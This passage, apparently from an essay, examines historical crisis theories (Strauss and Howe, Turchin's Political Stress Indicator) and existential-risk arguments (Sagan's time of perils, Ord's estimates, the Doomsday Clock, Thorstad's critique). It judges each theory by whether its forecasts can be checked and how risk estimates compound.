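| American Revolution | 1773–1794 | 21 | 98 |
| American Civil War | 1860–1865 | 5 | 87 |
| Depression and Second World War | 1929–1946 | 17 | 69 |
| Present Crisis, according to Howe | 2008–about 2033 | 25 | 79 |

The financial crash of 2008 came close to the predicted start, which deserves some credit. But past Crises began 69 to 110 years apart, so the next one could have begun at any time from 1998 to 2039, and the attacks of September 2001 would have fitted too. The completed Crises lasted 5 to 29 years, so one that began in 2008 could end anywhere from 2013 to 2037.

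In this theory, the last stage of a crisis is a climax that forces people to settle their conflicts, after which a new civic order begins. Historians can recognise such a settlement afterwards, but neither book gives a measurement that would identify the climax while it is happening. By Howe's revised dates, the original forecast of an ending around 2026 is wrong. If there is no settlement by the late 2030s, the revised forecast will be wrong too.

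### Turchin's forecast for the 2010s

Peter Turchin, a scientist at the University of Connecticut who builds mathematical models of history, made a forecast that is easier to check. In a letter to *Nature* in 2010, he wrote that the next decade was "likely to be a period of growing instability" in the United States and western Europe. *The 2010 structural-demographic forecast for the 2010–2020 decade* (Turchin and Korotayev, 2020) tested his forecast against data on protests.

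The theory behind it, which the sociologist Jack Goldstone first proposed, compares revolutions to earthquakes. Nobody can predict the trigger, but pressure builds up slowly and we can measure it. The model calculates a Political Stress Indicator, Ψ, by multiplying three quantities:

Ψ = mass mobilisation potential × elite mobilisation potential × state fiscal distress

Mass mobilisation potential rises when wages fall behind economic output per person, when more people live in cities, and when people in their twenties make up more of the population. Elite mobilisation potential rises when too many wealthy or ambitious people compete for the available income and government posts. State fiscal distress is the national debt as a share of the economy, multiplied by the share of people who distrust the government.

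These pressures reinforce one another. When workers' wages lag, more of the surplus goes to the elite, so more people join it and compete for positions. The model multiplies the three quantities, so if each rises by 25 per cent, the indicator almost doubles.

Turchin and Korotayev used an international archive to count anti-government demonstrations, defined as peaceful gatherings of at least 100 people, and riots, defined as violent clashes involving more than 100. In the United States, both had been rare for decades before 2010, then became about ten times as frequent. Britain followed the same pattern. The data ended in 2018, so they leave out the large protests of 2020.

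Turchin predicted a reversal, which is much harder than predicting that a trend will continue, and he did so when some well-known authors were celebrating the decline of violence. The result is real evidence that his thinking has merit, though it has several weaknesses.

The forecaster was one of the two people who assessed the forecast. The original prediction also gave no number of riots or protests that would have counted as failure. Instability had been so low that it had little room to fall further. The theory mainly concerns collective violence, but after 2010 peaceful demonstrations in America were five times as common as riots.

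The test also doesn't show whether the model was right about the cause. France, Italy and Spain had similar increases, although nobody had built a full version of the model for them. The same pressures may have caused those increases, but the financial crisis and the spread of social media could also explain a rise in so many countries at once. Turchin had also found a simpler cycle. According to Time, he found that American turmoil peaked about every fifty years between 1870 and 1970, which made another peak due around 2020. Turchin and Korotayev left this cycle out of the model, but it alone would have led to much the same forecast.

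Unlike the other theories so far, this one gives a measurable sign that a crisis is ending, a fall in the pressures that make up Ψ. Turchin and Korotayev stress that higher living standards are not enough if the elite remains too large. They found no such fall by 2020. Past periods of heightened instability typically lasted 10 to 15 years, so this one would end between 2021 and 2026 if we count from 2011, or between 2030 and 2035 if we count from 2020. If the pressures stayed high for decades and unrest faded anyway, that would be evidence against the theory.

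Neither Turchin nor Strauss and Howe give any reason to expect a change in the human species. Turchin and Korotayev list studies of about twenty crises, including the fall of the Roman Republic, the English Civil War and the French Revolution. Governments fell and many people died, but human beings did not become a different kind of being, and the survivors' descendants eventually had another crisis. In Strauss and Howe's cycle, a Crisis leads to another High. Someone who accepts either theory should expect the present troubles to end and later ones to follow, rather than a final transformation.

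### The time of perils

In *Pale Blue Dot* (1994), the astronomer Carl Sagan suggested that any technological civilisation goes through a "time of perils", when it has gained the power to destroy itself but has not yet learned to control that power. Some civilisations survive it and others perish. Derek Parfit had the same idea in mind when he wrote of the hinge of history. Both expected the danger to fall if people acted wisely and spread beyond the Earth.

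In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord estimated a one in six chance of an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. He attributed most of that risk to AI that does not share human goals (one in ten), followed by engineered pandemics (one in thirty). He put nuclear war and climate change at about one in a thousand each, and all natural risks together at about one in ten thousand.

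These figures are one careful person's judgement, and Ord warned that each could easily be three times too high or too low. Surviving the century would be only weak evidence about whether he was right. If the risk is one in six, humanity has a five in six chance of surviving, and survival would be only 1.2 times as likely if there were no risk at all.

The best-known public gauge of danger is the Doomsday Clock, which the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists set to 85 seconds to midnight in January 2026, the closest it has ever been. A board of experts chooses the setting after discussing nuclear weapons, climate change, biological threats and new technologies such as AI. The setting reflects how worried they are compared with earlier years, not a probability or the time left. The clock began in 1947 at seven minutes to midnight because the artist who designed it thought that looked good. In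 1991 it stood at 17 minutes, twelve times as far from midnight as in 2026, but nobody has shown that the danger is now twelve times as great. It did not move during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, which was over within weeks. The clock has stood within minutes of midnight for almost eighty years, so it can't show that we are in the last stage of a crisis.

### Does the danger have to end?

The time of perils hypothesis combines two separate claims, that existential risk is high now and that it will later fall a long way. In *Existential Risk Pessimism and the Time of Perils* (2022), the philosopher David Thorstad showed that a common argument for the enormous value of preventing a catastrophe, that it saves a vast future, depends on the second claim. If risk stays high, there is no vast future to save, because another catastrophe will soon follow.

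Suppose that each century humanity survives is equally valuable, and that every century carries a one in six risk of extinction. Humanity would then survive 5 more centuries on average, including this one. If we removed all the risk from this century and left the later risk alone, the average would rise to 6. Making this century perfectly safe is therefore worth one extra century, and this is true at any constant level of risk. At one in two the average rises from 1 to 2, and at one in a hundred it rises from 99 to 100.

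The next table starts with the same one in six risk but lets it fall later. The number of dangerous centuries includes our own.

| Dangerous centuries | Risk per century afterwards | Centuries gained by making this one safe |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | It never falls | 1 |
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 17 |
| 1 | 1 in 10,000 | 1,667 |
| 10 | 1 in 10,000 | 324 |
| 20 | 1 in 10,000 | 53 |
| 50 | 1 in 10,000 | 1.2 |

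So the danger must fall very far, and soon. If that takes fifty centuries, humanity will almost certainly not live to see the safe period, and the gain is barely larger than if the risk had never fallen. Thorstad's argument shows that a high estimate of present danger is no evidence for a safe future. If anything, a long series of dangerous inventions is a reason to expect more of them. The argument doesn't show that risk will stay high, and we would still have excellent reasons to protect the eight billion people alive today.

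Defenders reply that settling space would lower the risk. If two self-sufficient worlds each faced an independent one in six risk, the chance of losing both in the same century would be one in 36. Settlement works well against asteroids and fairly well against nuclear war, but badly against dangers that can travel between worlds, such as hostile AI. Ord puts the risk from AI alone at one in ten. If that risk came back every century and settlement removed all the others, making this century safe would gain less than two centuries. Self-sufficient settlements may also take centuries to build.

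Ord could reply that the AI risk need not come back, because much of it may be limited to the period when people first build machines more capable than themselves. If they get through that period safely, the machines might help to detect new diseases, prevent wars and stop anyone from building something more dangerous. This is the more promising reply because it explains how risk could fall sharply and soon. Thorstad objects that it depends on several strong assumptions. Such AI must arrive before some other disaster, its makers must keep it under control, and it must then keep nearly every other risk low for thousands of years.

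The reply also limits how anyone can use the time of perils in an argument about the singularity. If we expect the danger to end because superhuman AI will soon make the world safe, we have already assumed that superhuman AI is near, so we can't also use the end of the danger as separate evidence that it is near.
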